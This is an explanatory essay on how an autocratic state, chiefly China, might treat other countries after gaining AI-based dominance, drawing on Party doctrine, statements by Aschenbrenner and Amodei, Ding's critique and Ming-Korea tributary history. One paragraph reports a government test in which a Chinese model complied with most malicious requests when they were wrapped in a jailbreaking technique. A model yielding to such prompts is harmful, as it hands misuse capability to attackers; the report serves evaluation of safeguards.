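# What an autocratic state would do with AI-based dominance over other states

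## The question, the assumed victory and the possible outcomes

Advanced artificial intelligence might give a single state enough military and economic power to overcome all the others. If that state were an autocracy, where the rulers answer to neither voters nor independent courts, its rulers could set the terms for everyone else. There are roughly three views of what those terms would be. The autocracy might impose its own political system abroad. It might demand deference, as strong states have often done with weak ones, while leaving other countries' institutions mostly in place. Or it might secure itself and leave other governments alone. Most of the debate concerns China under the Communist Party. China trails the United States in AI in late 2026, so its victory is assumed only for the sake of argument.

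### What the victory would consist of

A *hegemon* is a state so much stronger than all others that it can set the terms of its relations with them. AI could in principle produce an extreme kind of hegemon, one with a *decisive strategic advantage*, which is a lead large enough to overcome all rivals combined. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how believers in this outcome expect it to come about. They expect AI systems to first take over most AI research. Progress then no longer depends on human researchers, and whoever has the better system improves faster, so even a small lead keeps growing. The leader next applies its systems to weapons and industry, producing cyberattacks that disable an enemy's nuclear retaliation, missile defences good enough to end mutual deterrence, coordinated drone swarms, and factories that multiply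 their output. By then it could disarm any opponent quickly and with little harm to itself.

Any of these steps might fail, and the autocrats' intentions matter only if two further conditions hold. They must control their own AI, and people who expect humanity to lose control of such systems think that no government wins the race. They must also still be in power at home, which Amadori and colleagues treat as an open question for any state that "wins". This section assumes that every step succeeds and both conditions hold.

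A lead in AI models is much smaller than dominance over other states. It means only that one country's laboratories have the systems that score highest on tests. The United States has had such a lead for years, and China still has its army, its nuclear weapons and its own AI laboratories. In data through December 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months.

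The distance has probably not shrunk since. In April the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that in late November the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, and the best Chinese model 47. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state press, had put the gap at only around 3 percent. That is hard to reconcile with an 18-point difference on the index, though Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that put Chinese models somewhat further behind. Chinese models also trail in skills with military uses. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK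 AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. American laboratories also have roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as Chinese ones, according to an estimate in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*.

In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) thinks neither side is likely to gain a lead large enough for hegemony. He argues that Chinese laboratories follow too closely behind American ones, and that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. These are reasons to doubt that the victory will happen, but they don't affect what an autocracy would do with it.

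### Which autocracy

China is the main case because it is the autocracy closest to the AI frontier. In an essay summarised in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, gives the usual reasons for focusing on China: it is second only to the United States in AI, it is the country most likely to overtake the United States, and its autocratic government runs a high-tech surveillance state. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a strange argument, since Amodei grants that the people most likely to suffer from the Chinese Communist Party's AI-enabled repression are Chinese. The objection is reasonable, because a government that represses its own citizens may not want to govern other countries, and the claim that it does needs a separate argument.

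Chinese policy documents do not contain that argument. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the tasks humans do. They want a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals and government offices, although the military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI blueprint, mentions neither general intelligence nor superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. These documents contain no plan for what the Party would do after victory, so guesses about it have to rest on the Party's conduct and doctrine, and on what other dominant states have done.

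An autocratic hegemon could also emerge outside China. Transformer reports that Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, names Russia as well as China as an adversary that would own AI if America did not. A Russian victory would raise the same question, but Russia's record differs from China's. In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery counts Russia, along with America and France, among the states that have covertly backed coups abroad, and finds almost no such history in China.

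A democracy could also become autocratic if its leaders used AI to escape elections, courts and the need for willing soldiers and officials. Amodei shares this worry, and his central demand, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, is that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Axios reports that he also ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. Since the leading laboratories are American, an American autocrat would be technologically closest to dominance. He would also inherit a worldwide network of alliances and a tradition of promoting American institutions abroad, so evidence about Chinese restraint or ambition would be a poor guide to what he would do.

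### A ladder of demands

It helps to separate a country's *regime*, the rules that decide who governs it and how, from its government of the day. A hegemon can bring down a prime minister and leave the elections alone. Its possible demands then form a ladder, starting with those that touch a country's domestic politics least:

1. No rival military or AI programme. Other states govern themselves as they like but may not build anything that could threaten the hegemon. Amadori and colleagues describe a version of this, in which the winner forcibly stops all other AI programmes by threat or by attack.
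2. Deference in foreign policy. Other states drop hostile alliances, refuse foreign bases and side with the hegemon on the issues it cares about. A region in which one power limits other states' foreign and security choices and keeps rival powers out is its *sphere of influence*.
3. Limits on speech and asylum that touch the hegemon. Other states send back fugitives, stop exiles from organising and restrain their own newspapers on a few subjects. The likely motive is *regime security*, the safety of the ruling group's hold on power, as distinct from the safety of the country.
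4. A friendly government. The hegemon vetoes or removes particular leaders, and the institutions stay.
5. The hegemon's type of regime. An autocratic hegemon ends competitive elections and puts something like its own system in their place. *Regime imposition* is the use of force or coercion by one state to create, change or preserve another state's political institutions. *Autocracy promotion* covers any deliberate effort to make other states autocratic, including money and training, but not support for whichever government happens to be in power.
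6. Direct rule. The hegemon annexes the country or governs it through its own officials.

Even on the bottom rung, a country that has given up its army and its AI programme cannot refuse the next demand, so it stays free only as long as the hegemon has no interest in taking its freedom away. Such a world may already be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a world order with a single top decision-maker that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively controls the main features of its domain. The definition doesn't depend on whether Canadians still elect their parliament. It is at least conceivable that a hegemon would stop at this rung, because Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed something close to it for the reverse case, in which the United States is on the point of certain victory. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote,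 he imagines the United States offering China non-interference in Chinese affairs and a share of AI's peaceful benefits in return for a non-proliferation regime.

The outcomes higher on the ladder are harder to tell apart. A hegemon that vetoes one unfriendly candidate has changed a government. If it vetoes every unfriendly candidate for thirty years, it has also changed the regime, even if the constitution stays the same, because voters no longer decide who governs them.

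People who expect imposition think the hegemon would impose its own type of regime on most countries and rule some directly. People who expect deference think it would mostly limit its demands to foreign policy and speech, and insist on a friendly government only in nearby or troublesome countries. One model for deference is a *tributary order*, in which lesser states acknowledge a superior's rank and receive trade, recognition or protection, while mostly governing themselves. Another is *tianxia*, "all under heaven", a Chinese idea of a single world order that the philosopher Zhao Tingyang has revived. People who expect China to leave other governments alone place it on the bottom rung of the ladder or off it. Their view fits China's declared principle of *non-interference*, that states should stay out of one another's internal affairs.

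Nothing obliges a hegemon to pick one rung for the whole world. Here is a rough reading of what each view implies for a dominant China, place by place:

| Place | If China imposes its system | If China demands deference | If China leaves others alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Direct rule | Direct rule, perhaps with some autonomy | Probably direct rule all the same |
| Neighbours | China's type of regime | Deference in foreign policy, limits on speech, sometimes a friendly government | Disarmament at most |
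| Former rivals, above all the United States | China's type of regime | Disarmament, deference in foreign policy, limits on speech | Disarmament at most |
| Distant states | China's type of regime, perhaps later | Deference on a few issues | No demands |

Taiwan is the least useful case for distinguishing between the views. Beijing regards the island as Chinese territory, so even a Party with no wish to change other countries' institutions would probably take it, and the seizure would be weak evidence about its plans for Brazil. The treatment of former rivals would be better evidence but still ambiguous, because a hegemon that feared their recovery would have security reasons to interfere in their politics. The clearest evidence would come from a distant country that posed no threat, such as Uruguay, because security could hardly explain why the Party insisted on one-party rule there.

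### What people fear when they fear that China will win

Panickssery collects statements by technologists and politicians on why America must win the AI race, and finds that they shift between three threats. The first is conquest, in which China overthrows and controls the US government, maybe as part of a general domination of the world. The second is loss of prestige, in which China becomes richer and more admired, and much of the world copies its governance and culture as many countries now copy America's. The third is entrenchment, in which the Chinese Communist Party uses AI to make itself impossible to overthrow, whereas an American victory would have let the United States replace it.

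Of these, only conquest belongs on the upper rungs of the ladder. Loss of prestige involves no demand. An entrenched Party needs nothing from foreigners except perhaps their disarmament, and most of its victims live in China. Its entrenchment would still be a case of *lock-in*, in which particular values or rulers become very hard to displace for a very long time.

Several of the statements combine two fears. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warns of nations that would use AI to "cement and expand their power", where cementing power is entrenchment and expanding it is closer to conquest. Senator Ted Cruz begins with the idea that the winner's values will show up in AI, and in the next sentence raises global surveillance and control by a communist nation. In the passage Panickssery quotes, Amodei worries about repression that citizens could hardly reform or overthrow, which is an unusually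 direct description of entrenchment. Panickssery reads most of the other statements as fears of conquest, and thinks those fears are unfounded because he does not regard China as an aggressive country.

"Winning" also has a commercial sense. Transformer reports that David Sacks, while White House AI adviser, defined it as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. China could win in this sense without a decisive strategic advantage. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report from November, describes China's release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a deliberate strategy to expand global dependence. Drexel worries about the values inside such models, since Chinese regulations require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values". This outcome is closest to loss of prestige, except that the values would spread through models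 people use because they are cheap, whether or not those people admire China.

These differences affect what would count as safety. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She attributes this mainly to anxiety about losing. A clear answer is also hard to give when people are guarding against different things. A lead of some months at the frontier might protect against conquest, but it would do little to keep cheap Chinese models out of poorer countries, and it would prevent entrenchment only if someone used it against the Party.

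Panickssery's list also omits the outcomes in the middle of the ladder. A dominant China could dictate other states' alliances and have its critics silenced in Paris and Jakarta without overthrowing any government, and none of his three threats covers this. So even completely refuting the fear of conquest would not show that China would leave other countries alone. One reader replied to Panickssery that if China had a monopoly on superintelligence and could take over the world with almost no difficulty, it would obviously do so. Perhaps it would, but "take over the world" could mean any rung of the ladder, and the reader does not specify which.

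## The case that it would impose its own political system

The best argument for imposition starts from self-defence. It does not assume that the Chinese Communist Party wants to spread communism or cares how Uruguayans govern themselves, only that it wants to stay in power at home:

1. The Party sees free societies as a threat to its own survival.
2. Victory over other states would not end the threat. Exiles would still organise, foreign media would still publish, and working democracies would still show Chinese citizens that they could live differently.
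3. With overwhelming power, the Party could cheaply replace free governments with ones built like itself.
4. A rational ruler removes a threat to his rule if he can do so cheaply.

If all four claims hold, the Party can be expected to impose its type of regime worldwide, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe after 1945. This would include even distant and harmless countries, because a free Uruguay can host exiles and set an example just as a free Japan can.

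### The Party's fear of free societies

The Party put this fear in writing most explicitly in Document No. 9, a notice that the General Office of its Central Committee sent to officials across the country in April 2013. The Party did not intend it for the public, but Mingjing, a Chinese-language magazine based in the United States, obtained it and printed it that September. ChinaFile, which published an English translation as *Document 9* (2013), was confident that the text was authentic but unsure whether it expressed the view of the central leadership or of one faction. That doubt matters less now, because the notice itself records the central leadership's approval and a retrospective, ChinaFile's *Document 9, 10 Years Later* (2023), finds in it many of the major themes of Xi Jinping's rule.

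The General Office lists seven ideas that officials should resist. Five come from the West: constitutional democracy, universal values, civil society, free-market economics and a press outside Party control. The other two are criticism of the Party's history and claims that China's economic reforms have gone too far or not far enough. The General Office treats all seven as attacks on the Party's rule. It says, for example, that people who call for constitutional democracy want to undermine the Party's leadership and bring Western political systems to China.

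The General Office also thinks that much of the danger comes from abroad. It says the mistaken ideas fill overseas media and enter China through the internet and underground channels. It also says that Western embassies, news organisations and charities cultivate opponents of the government inside the country, and that dissidents and foreign "anti-China forces" rely on each other's support. It expects that as long as the Party rules, these forces will keep pressing for reform and keep aiming "Color Revolutions" at China, meaning popular uprisings like those that toppled governments in Georgia and Ukraine.

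Later security doctrine reflects the same outlook. China Leadership Monitor's *The Edge of an Abyss* traces the Party's concern with regime security back to 1949 and finds that no other goal has taken up as much of its time and resources. In 2014 Xi made this concern the centre of a broad security concept. Under that concept, according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Total National Security Paradigm*, officials should give equal weight to threats that no army can resolve, because these could do as much damage as a military defeat. Greitens (2023), in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*, finds that at the start of Xi's third term Chinese leaders still put regime security first, saw internal and external threats as connected, and preferred to prevent threats rather than respond to them. The preference for prevention supports the case for imposition most, because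 a government that holds it won't wait for an exile movement to become dangerous.

In May 2025 the Chinese government published a white paper on national security. The Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History* quotes its full definition of national security, which makes political security the "root". Mathieu Duchâtel, a China specialist at the Institut Montaigne, notes the same priority in The Tribune's *China's new national security, White paper reveals paranoia*. In coverage of the white paper by Global Times (2025), a Party newspaper, the Chinese security expert Song Zhongping listed "color revolution attempts" among the country's internal threats.

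In the same white paper, the Chinese government (2025) rejects "coercion and pressure in the name of security". That statement is weak evidence of restraint, because a government that can't yet coerce everyone gives up little by promising not to.

The Party's fear also has some basis. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also sets out a stronger position, that autocracy is no longer an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. A Party official who read this would probably think Document No. 9 had been right.

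There is good evidence that the Party fears free societies, but much less that it sees changing them as the solution. The General Office's instructions in Document No. 9 are all domestic: tighten the Party's leadership over ideology, teach officials to recognise false theories, keep the media loyal and clean up the internet. Their domestic focus doesn't prove much, because in 2013 China could not have changed how a country like France chose its government.

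Another passage fits the case less well. The General Office says universal values persuade some Chinese people because the West has long dominated economics, military affairs, science and technology, which makes its arguments "confusing and deceptive". An AI victory would end that dominance, so by this account free societies should become less threatening once they have lost.

### What would be left of the threat after victory

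A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, gives two reasons for a totalitarian state to worry about free rivals. They might overthrow it, or their example might make its subjects restless and lead to reforms that bring the system down, as happened in the Soviet bloc. A global totalitarian regime would face neither danger. But the hegemon could prevent its overthrow by disarming everyone else, which is the least intrusive form of dominance. Only the example of free states, spread by exiles and journalists, could give the Party a defensive reason to impose its own system on them.

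In a 2005 Econlib summary of his chapter on the risk of stable totalitarianism, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes last only if they solve the problem of succession. As long as free states exist, he says, a totalitarian state must expose its potential future leaders to "demoralizing outside influences" to avoid falling dangerously behind its rivals. This is a serious concern even for a regime with perfect AI policing, because drones can stop a crowd but are not much use against a general secretary who no longer believes in the system and decides to reform it.

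But Caplan's mechanism depends on competition. A hegemon whose rivals have no armies or AI programmes doesn't need to keep up with anyone. It could close the country off and raise its future leaders on Party texts, though it would lose some foreign science and trade. His argument is therefore a stronger reason to disarm free states than to convert them. It is a reason to convert them only if the Party could not or would not shut out foreign influence.

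A hegemon might also stop fearing for its hold on power. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments need to rule harshly only if they are scared of being overthrown. If everyone living under the Party knew that a revolt was impossible, because tiny drones would incapacitate anyone who tried violence, its leaders might tolerate some protest and dissident speech. The same reasoning would apply to speech in other countries, such as Canada.

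The essay also contains the obvious reply, that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed control even when firmly entrenched. All of those regimes could still fall, so the historical record doesn't quite cover a regime that can't. But there is some reason to think the Party's fear doesn't match the actual danger. In 2013 the General Office counted open letters, petitions and documentary films as part of the assault on the Party, although none was at all likely to bring it down. The Party already controlled the army, the police and the press at the time, so it may well go on worrying about such things after it controls the world.

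Even a frightened hegemon could stop short of imposing its own system on other states. It could make their governments hand over exiles and silence newspapers that criticise the Party, while leaving their elections alone. The only threat this would not remove is the example set by successful democracies. Denmark would still be a rich and peaceful democracy even if no Danish newspaper ever mentioned China again, and some Chinese citizens would know it.

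Taiwan is the most damaging democratic example for the Party. The Effective Altruism Forum essay uses it to argue that China's lack of liberalism comes from the Party's system and not from Chinese culture. But a dominant China would probably absorb Taiwan on any of the three views. The remaining democracies would all be foreign. The Party could keep telling its citizens that foreign institutions don't suit Chinese conditions, and its victory would give it better evidence for that claim.

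The case for imposition therefore depends most on the claim that free governments would still threaten the Party after its victory, and that only converting them could remove the threat. The Party's own texts show that it fears their example. If its victory were total, removing them would more or less have to be easy, and assuming that the rulers are rational isn't asking much. But if the power of that example would fade, or if censorship at home and silence abroad could contain it, a rational Party would have no defensive reason to change anyone's constitution. The ease of imposition can't make up for the lack of a reason. Although a slight fear is enough to bring imposition about when it takes almost no effort, even a slight reluctance would be enough to prevent it.

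### What Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic claim

The best-known warnings about a Chinese AI victory are mostly about what the Party would be able to do, and they don't include the regime-security argument.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the earliest of these arguments in 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that authoritarians could use superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to conquer the world and enforce total control at home. An army and police force of obedient robots would end the risk of coups and rebellions, so a dictator could lock in his rule. This comes close to predicting that an autocracy would impose its system on other states, but Aschenbrenner says he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions. He allows that it might behave responsibly and leave other countries alone, though he does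 not want to rely on that.

His evidence for not betting on it is uneven. Mao's mass killings, the camps for Uyghurs and the surveillance of text messages show how the Party treats people it already rules, and it regards Hong Kong and Taiwan as Chinese. He also mentions that police call in the families of Chinese students who protest abroad. This does reach across borders, but it is meant to silence critics of China, not to change the host country's government. The China-centred world order that he says the Party openly seeks could just as easily require other states to defer to China as to adopt its political system. His more general argument is that superintelligence would let its owner impose a "grand plan for humanity", and that almost anyone would find the temptation hard to resist. That may be true, but it would apply to an American president as well, and it assumes that the Party has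 such a plan for foreigners.

Amodei's scenario of a "global totalitarian dictatorship" combines two concerns. The first is that repression currently depends on people who may refuse orders, and AI would remove this limit. The second is that a country whose military alone controlled powerful AI could outwit every other country, a contest he compares to a war between humans and mice. He doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably deter such a country. AI might disable them, or the country might take over others through surveillance and propaganda alone, without ever creating a clear moment when a nuclear response makes sense. If he is right about this last possibility, a state could impose its political system on others without invading them.

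All of this concerns capability. Amodei is more careful about what is likely. He writes that the totalitarian outcome "may even be the default" within China and within other autocracies that buy its surveillance technology, but he doesn't say this about democracies. *Policy on the AI Exponential* repeats the point about capability, comparing a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. It proposes that democracies form a coalition to contain repressive regimes, but it adds no argument about what the Party would want from the countries it defeated.

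Arguing from capability is reasonable for deciding whether to prevent a Chinese victory, because intentions are hard to verify and can change, and nobody could correct a misjudgment of them afterwards. The argument is much less useful for predicting what the Party would do, since the same capability would allow it to do anything on the ladder. The regime-security argument identifies a motive, so it is the better case for imposition, even though its conclusion is less well known.

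Anthropic, the company Amodei heads, claims less than he does. Its policy paper *2028* (May 2026) warns of a scenario in which China nearly catches up with America in AI. In that scenario, Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, but China puts them to use faster, its hackers gain access to infrastructure in most countries, and its cheap data centres spread through poorer markets. The introduction mentions China overtaking America, but the scenario stops at near-parity, and Anthropic denies that the competition has a finish line. The harms it describes are authoritarian governments shaping the norms and rules for AI, and Chinese exports helping autocrats elsewhere suppress dissent. The paper does not predict that China would install a one-party government in a conquered democracy.

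### Conversion by attraction and dependence

Other countries could also adopt something like China's regime without Beijing demanding it. Governments copy states that succeed, and a China that had won the AI race would look like proof that one-party rule works. This fits the General Office's theory of Western influence. If Western power made Western values persuasive in China, Chinese power might make the Party's values persuasive elsewhere. Voluntary copying is not regime imposition, but voters in those countries could still lose the right to choose their government.

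The more specific worry is that other countries would come to depend on Chinese AI. Anthropic describes a scenario in which Huawei and Alibaba build data centres abroad, mostly in poorer countries, and fill them with Chinese models that are second-tier but cheap and good enough. It expects this to give the Party "significant influence over those markets", which is still far from control over a country's political system. Dependence could change a regime only if a government first ran important parts of its administration, such as courts, schools and tax offices, on Chinese systems and found it too expensive to switch.

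If the Party supplied other countries with AI, it could threaten to withdraw the service, but that threat would be at least as useful for getting a vote at the United Nations as for ending elections. Local rulers could use the systems to track their opponents, but this would strengthen whoever was in office and would mainly help those who already wanted to be autocrats. The models could also affect what people believe about how they should be governed, and only this would push a contented democracy towards one-party rule.

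Amodei makes the most extreme version of this argument. He thinks much more powerful AI agents that got to know their users over months or years could essentially brainwash many people into any ideology. Current Chinese models are nowhere near this, but they do show some political control over content. Drexel notes that Chinese rules require AI systems to uphold core socialist values. According to Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, DeepSeek's R1 model carried enough censorship that the American company Perplexity retrained a version to remove it.

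One test result that circulates in this debate measures models' safeguards against misuse, not their political bias. The US government's CAISI gave models overtly malicious requests together with a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording prompts so that a model ignores its safety training. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. The gap is large, but a model's compliance with malicious requests does not show whether it is neutral about Taiwan or repeats the Party line. To measure bias, a tester would have to put the same political questions to Chinese and American models, preferably in several languages, and score the answers for accuracy and slant.

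Even clear evidence of bias in a model would support the case for conversion only if the model's answers favored adopting the hegemon's political system in other countries. A refusal to discuss the Tiananmen massacre protects the Party's reputation, but it doesn't encourage Kenyans to abolish their parliament. Such refusals would fit a hegemon that wanted to limit speech about itself.

The dependence argument is stronger for models hosted in China than for the downloadable ones that have attracted most of the attention. Anthropic points out that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. The same is true of its censorship, as Perplexity's version shows, so a government with competent engineers can remove much of the slant it notices. But Anthropic also thinks that Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models to themselves. A government that rents such a model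 from a Chinese data centre can't retrain it, and may not notice when the supplier changes its answers.

### Ding's objections

In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticizes the 2028 paper. He objects first that the paper offers only two futures, one in which America leads and democracy is safe, and one in which authoritarian AI prevails. He thinks several other outcomes are more likely than either, and he finds it "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world.

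Ding thinks people make this leap because of technological determinism, the assumption that a technology carries its political effects wherever it goes. Americans once expected the internet to democratise China, Russia and Iran, and it didn't. He quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who argue that Chinese-style internet infrastructure should be no more able to make other countries repressive than the internet was to make them democratic, at least where the government has not already embraced authoritarianism. He also doubts that there are purely American and purely Chinese AI systems to choose between. Perplexity, an American company, offers its subscribers a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, for instance.

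Ding's other main objection is to Anthropic's expectation that a government would put new military AI capabilities into the field within weeks. He has studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they took far longer to spread. Electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. He adds that China is comparatively bad at adopting new technology, with businesses there using cloud computing at half the American rate.

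A reader who admires Ding's book commented that the post does not take seriously the possibility that AI could improve massively in a short time and, apart from one sentence, dismisses the possibility of AI improving itself. The complaint is mostly fair. Ding concedes that AI might differ from past technologies if it speeds up its own development. But his evidence against this is an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand, and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up after the AI. This shows that organisations had to adjust to the AI of that moment, but not that they will need decades to adjust to much better AI, which might do the cleaning up itself.

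The objection about speed matters less if China is already dominant. If its armed forces can overcome all others combined, we are assuming that they have already adopted AI. Slow adoption would still delay other states' dependence on China, because their courts and tax offices would have to reorganise around Chinese systems.

The objection about determinism doesn't depend on speed, because however good the AI is, either a local politician or the hegemon has to decide to use it against voters. Yoo and Mueller make an exception for governments that have already embraced authoritarianism, which are roughly the governments for which Amodei thinks a totalitarian outcome may be the default. The disagreement is therefore about democracies. Neither Amodei nor Anthropic has explained why cheap Chinese AI would lead politicians there to abolish elections if Beijing did not force them to.

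## The case that it would demand deference but not conversion

A dominant China could get most of what it wants from foreign governments without changing how they come to power. An elected prime minister can close an American base, hand over an exile or vote with Beijing at the United Nations as easily as a dictator can. If he does so reliably, the Party would gain little by abolishing elections in his country, and would then have to keep an unpopular government in office.

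The weaker country may also prefer such a bargain to the alternatives. Korea survived as a separate state beside a far larger China for about two thousand years. Ji-Young Lee argues in *Diplomatic Ritual as a Power Resource* (2016) that rituals of rank helped both sides live with the difference in power. Drawing on the political scientist Brantly Womack, Lee writes that the weak state in such a relationship mostly wants autonomy and security, while the strong one wants respect for its power and core interests. Each can often give the other what it wants without giving up much itself.

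### How the tributary order worked

The usual example is Korea under the Choson dynasty, which took power in 1392, when the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) ruled China. When a Korean king died, his court reported the death to the Ming emperor and asked him to recognise the crown prince. The emperor gave the dead king a posthumous title and granted the heir the title of king. This practice, called *investiture*, ranked the king below the emperor, but it also helped him at home, because a rival would find it harder to challenge a king whom the emperor had recognised.

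Korea then had to keep the relationship going. It sent three regular missions to China every year, one for the New Year and the others for the birthdays of the emperor and the imperial princes. It also had to use the Chinese calendar in its diplomacy, according to *Chosŏn Korea as Sojunghwa, the Small Central Civilization*. The Ming court issued new calendars each year, and Cha (2011), in *Was Joseon a Model or an Exception?*, reports that Korea was the only tributary state to receive them, with one copy for the king and a hundred for his people. The calendars were valuable enough that in 1543 students at China's national university demonstrated because they thought officials had distributed them unfairly.

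For most other states the main attraction was trade. The early Ming emperors banned all foreign trade except what came with tribute missions. Traders on tribute ships paid no duty, and the emperor gave gifts worth several times the tribute, so foreign rulers sent as many missions as they could. The Ming were in effect paying for deference, and they worried about the expense. The court told Vietnam, Champa (now central Vietnam) and Siam to send one small mission every three years, but Cha finds that they came almost every year. The Ryukyu Kingdom, now Okinawa, was a privileged middleman in this trade for almost 200 years.

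The Korean king governed for himself at home. Hongwu, the first Ming emperor, wrote that Korea was too remote for China to rule. His dynasty questioned four of the sixteen Korean successions it dealt with. It also asked Korea for troops thirteen times, but Lee finds little evidence that it used investiture as leverage to get them, except under the first and sixteenth kings. In 1449, the Ming asked for some 100,000 soldiers for Manchuria. King Sejong declined, saying he would do his duty as a tributary by defending his own territory.

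Both exceptions concerned Liaodong, the part of Manchuria that guards the approach to Beijing from the north-east. Hongwu withheld the imperial seal and edict from the first Choson king, T'aejo, on the grounds that Korean letters contained insulting puns. He held Korean envoys hostage and demanded that Korea hand over the men who had written the letters. The real target was probably one of these men, Chong To-jon, who was preparing a Korean campaign into Liaodong. In 1623 Injo overthrew the Korean king while the Manchus were threatening the same region, and the Ming recognised him on condition that he support the war against them. The Ming usually demanded only deference in foreign policy, but when they felt threatened they also demanded particular officials or set conditions for recognising a king.

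The Ming chose a much lighter arrangement with Korea than the one they had inherited from the Mongols, who governed China before them. The Mongols had replaced a Korean king with one they preferred, taken hostages and made Korea join their invasions of Japan.

The Ming did not trust the Koreans, though. Officials kept Korean envoys to fixed routes, restricted which books they could buy and banned almost all visitors from their lodgings. Cha describes how a minor official followed one envoy, Heo Bong, around Beijing to find out whom he was meeting.

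### Kang's long peace

David Kang, a political scientist, thinks this hierarchy kept East Asia peaceful for centuries. In *The Puzzle*, the opening chapter of his book *East Asia Before the West* (Kang 2010), he counts only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841. They were the Ming invasion and occupation of Vietnam, which he dates from 1407 to 1428, and Japan's invasion of Korea from 1592 to 1598. Japan initially sent over 160,000 troops, and the Ming sent more than 100,000 to help defend Korea, so the promise of protection was real. European states were formally equal over much of the same period and fought one another constantly.

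Kang's explanation is that everyone knew their rank and most accepted it. The smaller states did not call themselves China's equals, and in return China committed itself, credibly in his view, not to exploit those that accepted its authority. He also points out that the borders moved little. In an article for the Association for Asian Studies, he notes that the Yalu River has separated Korea from China since 1034, and that the border China and Vietnam agreed on in 1999 is essentially the one they first marked out in 1079.

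If Kang is right, China's past relations with its neighbours are the best historical evidence that a dominant state would settle for deference. China was much stronger than they were and no other state could balance it, yet it was mostly content for them to acknowledge its rank.

But the count of two wars is generous to China. It leaves out the Manchu invasions of Korea in 1627 and 1636, presumably because the Manchus had not yet conquered China and replaced the Ming with the Qing dynasty (1644–1912). The second invasion was fought over deference, since it followed Korea's refusal to transfer its allegiance from the Ming to the Manchus. The count also leaves out the Qing army that occupied Hanoi in 1788 to restore a deposed Vietnamese king. The Vietnamese drove it out within months, and the Qing emperor then recognised their leader as king. Even with these additions, a handful of wars in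 nearly five centuries is a good record. And the emperor's quick reversal suggests that he cared more about having a Vietnamese king who accepted his rank than about who that king was.

### Vietnam, the steppe and the cost of conquest

The Ming occupation of Vietnam is the most serious problem for Kang's view, because Vietnam was a tributary whose king had accepted investiture. After a usurper took the throne, the Yongle emperor sent an army in 1406, ostensibly to restore the old royal house, and in 1407 he annexed the country as the province of Jiaozhi. His officials opened Confucian schools, promoted Chinese dress and destroyed Vietnamese books. This was direct rule with an attempt at cultural conversion, the most intrusive form of dominance. Huh (2024), reviewing Sixiang Wang's *Boundless Winds of Empire*, concludes from the episode that accepting investiture did not protect a state from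 China.

A rebellion forced the Ming out of Vietnam in 1427. Vietnam's rulers kept sending tribute, but at home they called themselves emperors and used their own era names, which contradicted the Chinese emperor's claim to be supreme. The Ming tolerated this. When an official pointed out in 1482 that some Vietnamese reports were false and asked for a reprimand, the emperor punished the official. The dynasty had tried to absorb Vietnam and learned how hard that was, so it settled for deference that it had good reason to think was insincere.

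Korea also came closer to annexation than its reputation suggests. In 1608, when the Korean royal family was divided over the succession, the Ming official Li Chengliang proposed attacking Korea and making it part of China. In 1619, Ming officials made a similar proposal to put Korea under Chinese "protection". Neither plan went ahead, and by then the Ming were too weak to take on new commitments lightly.

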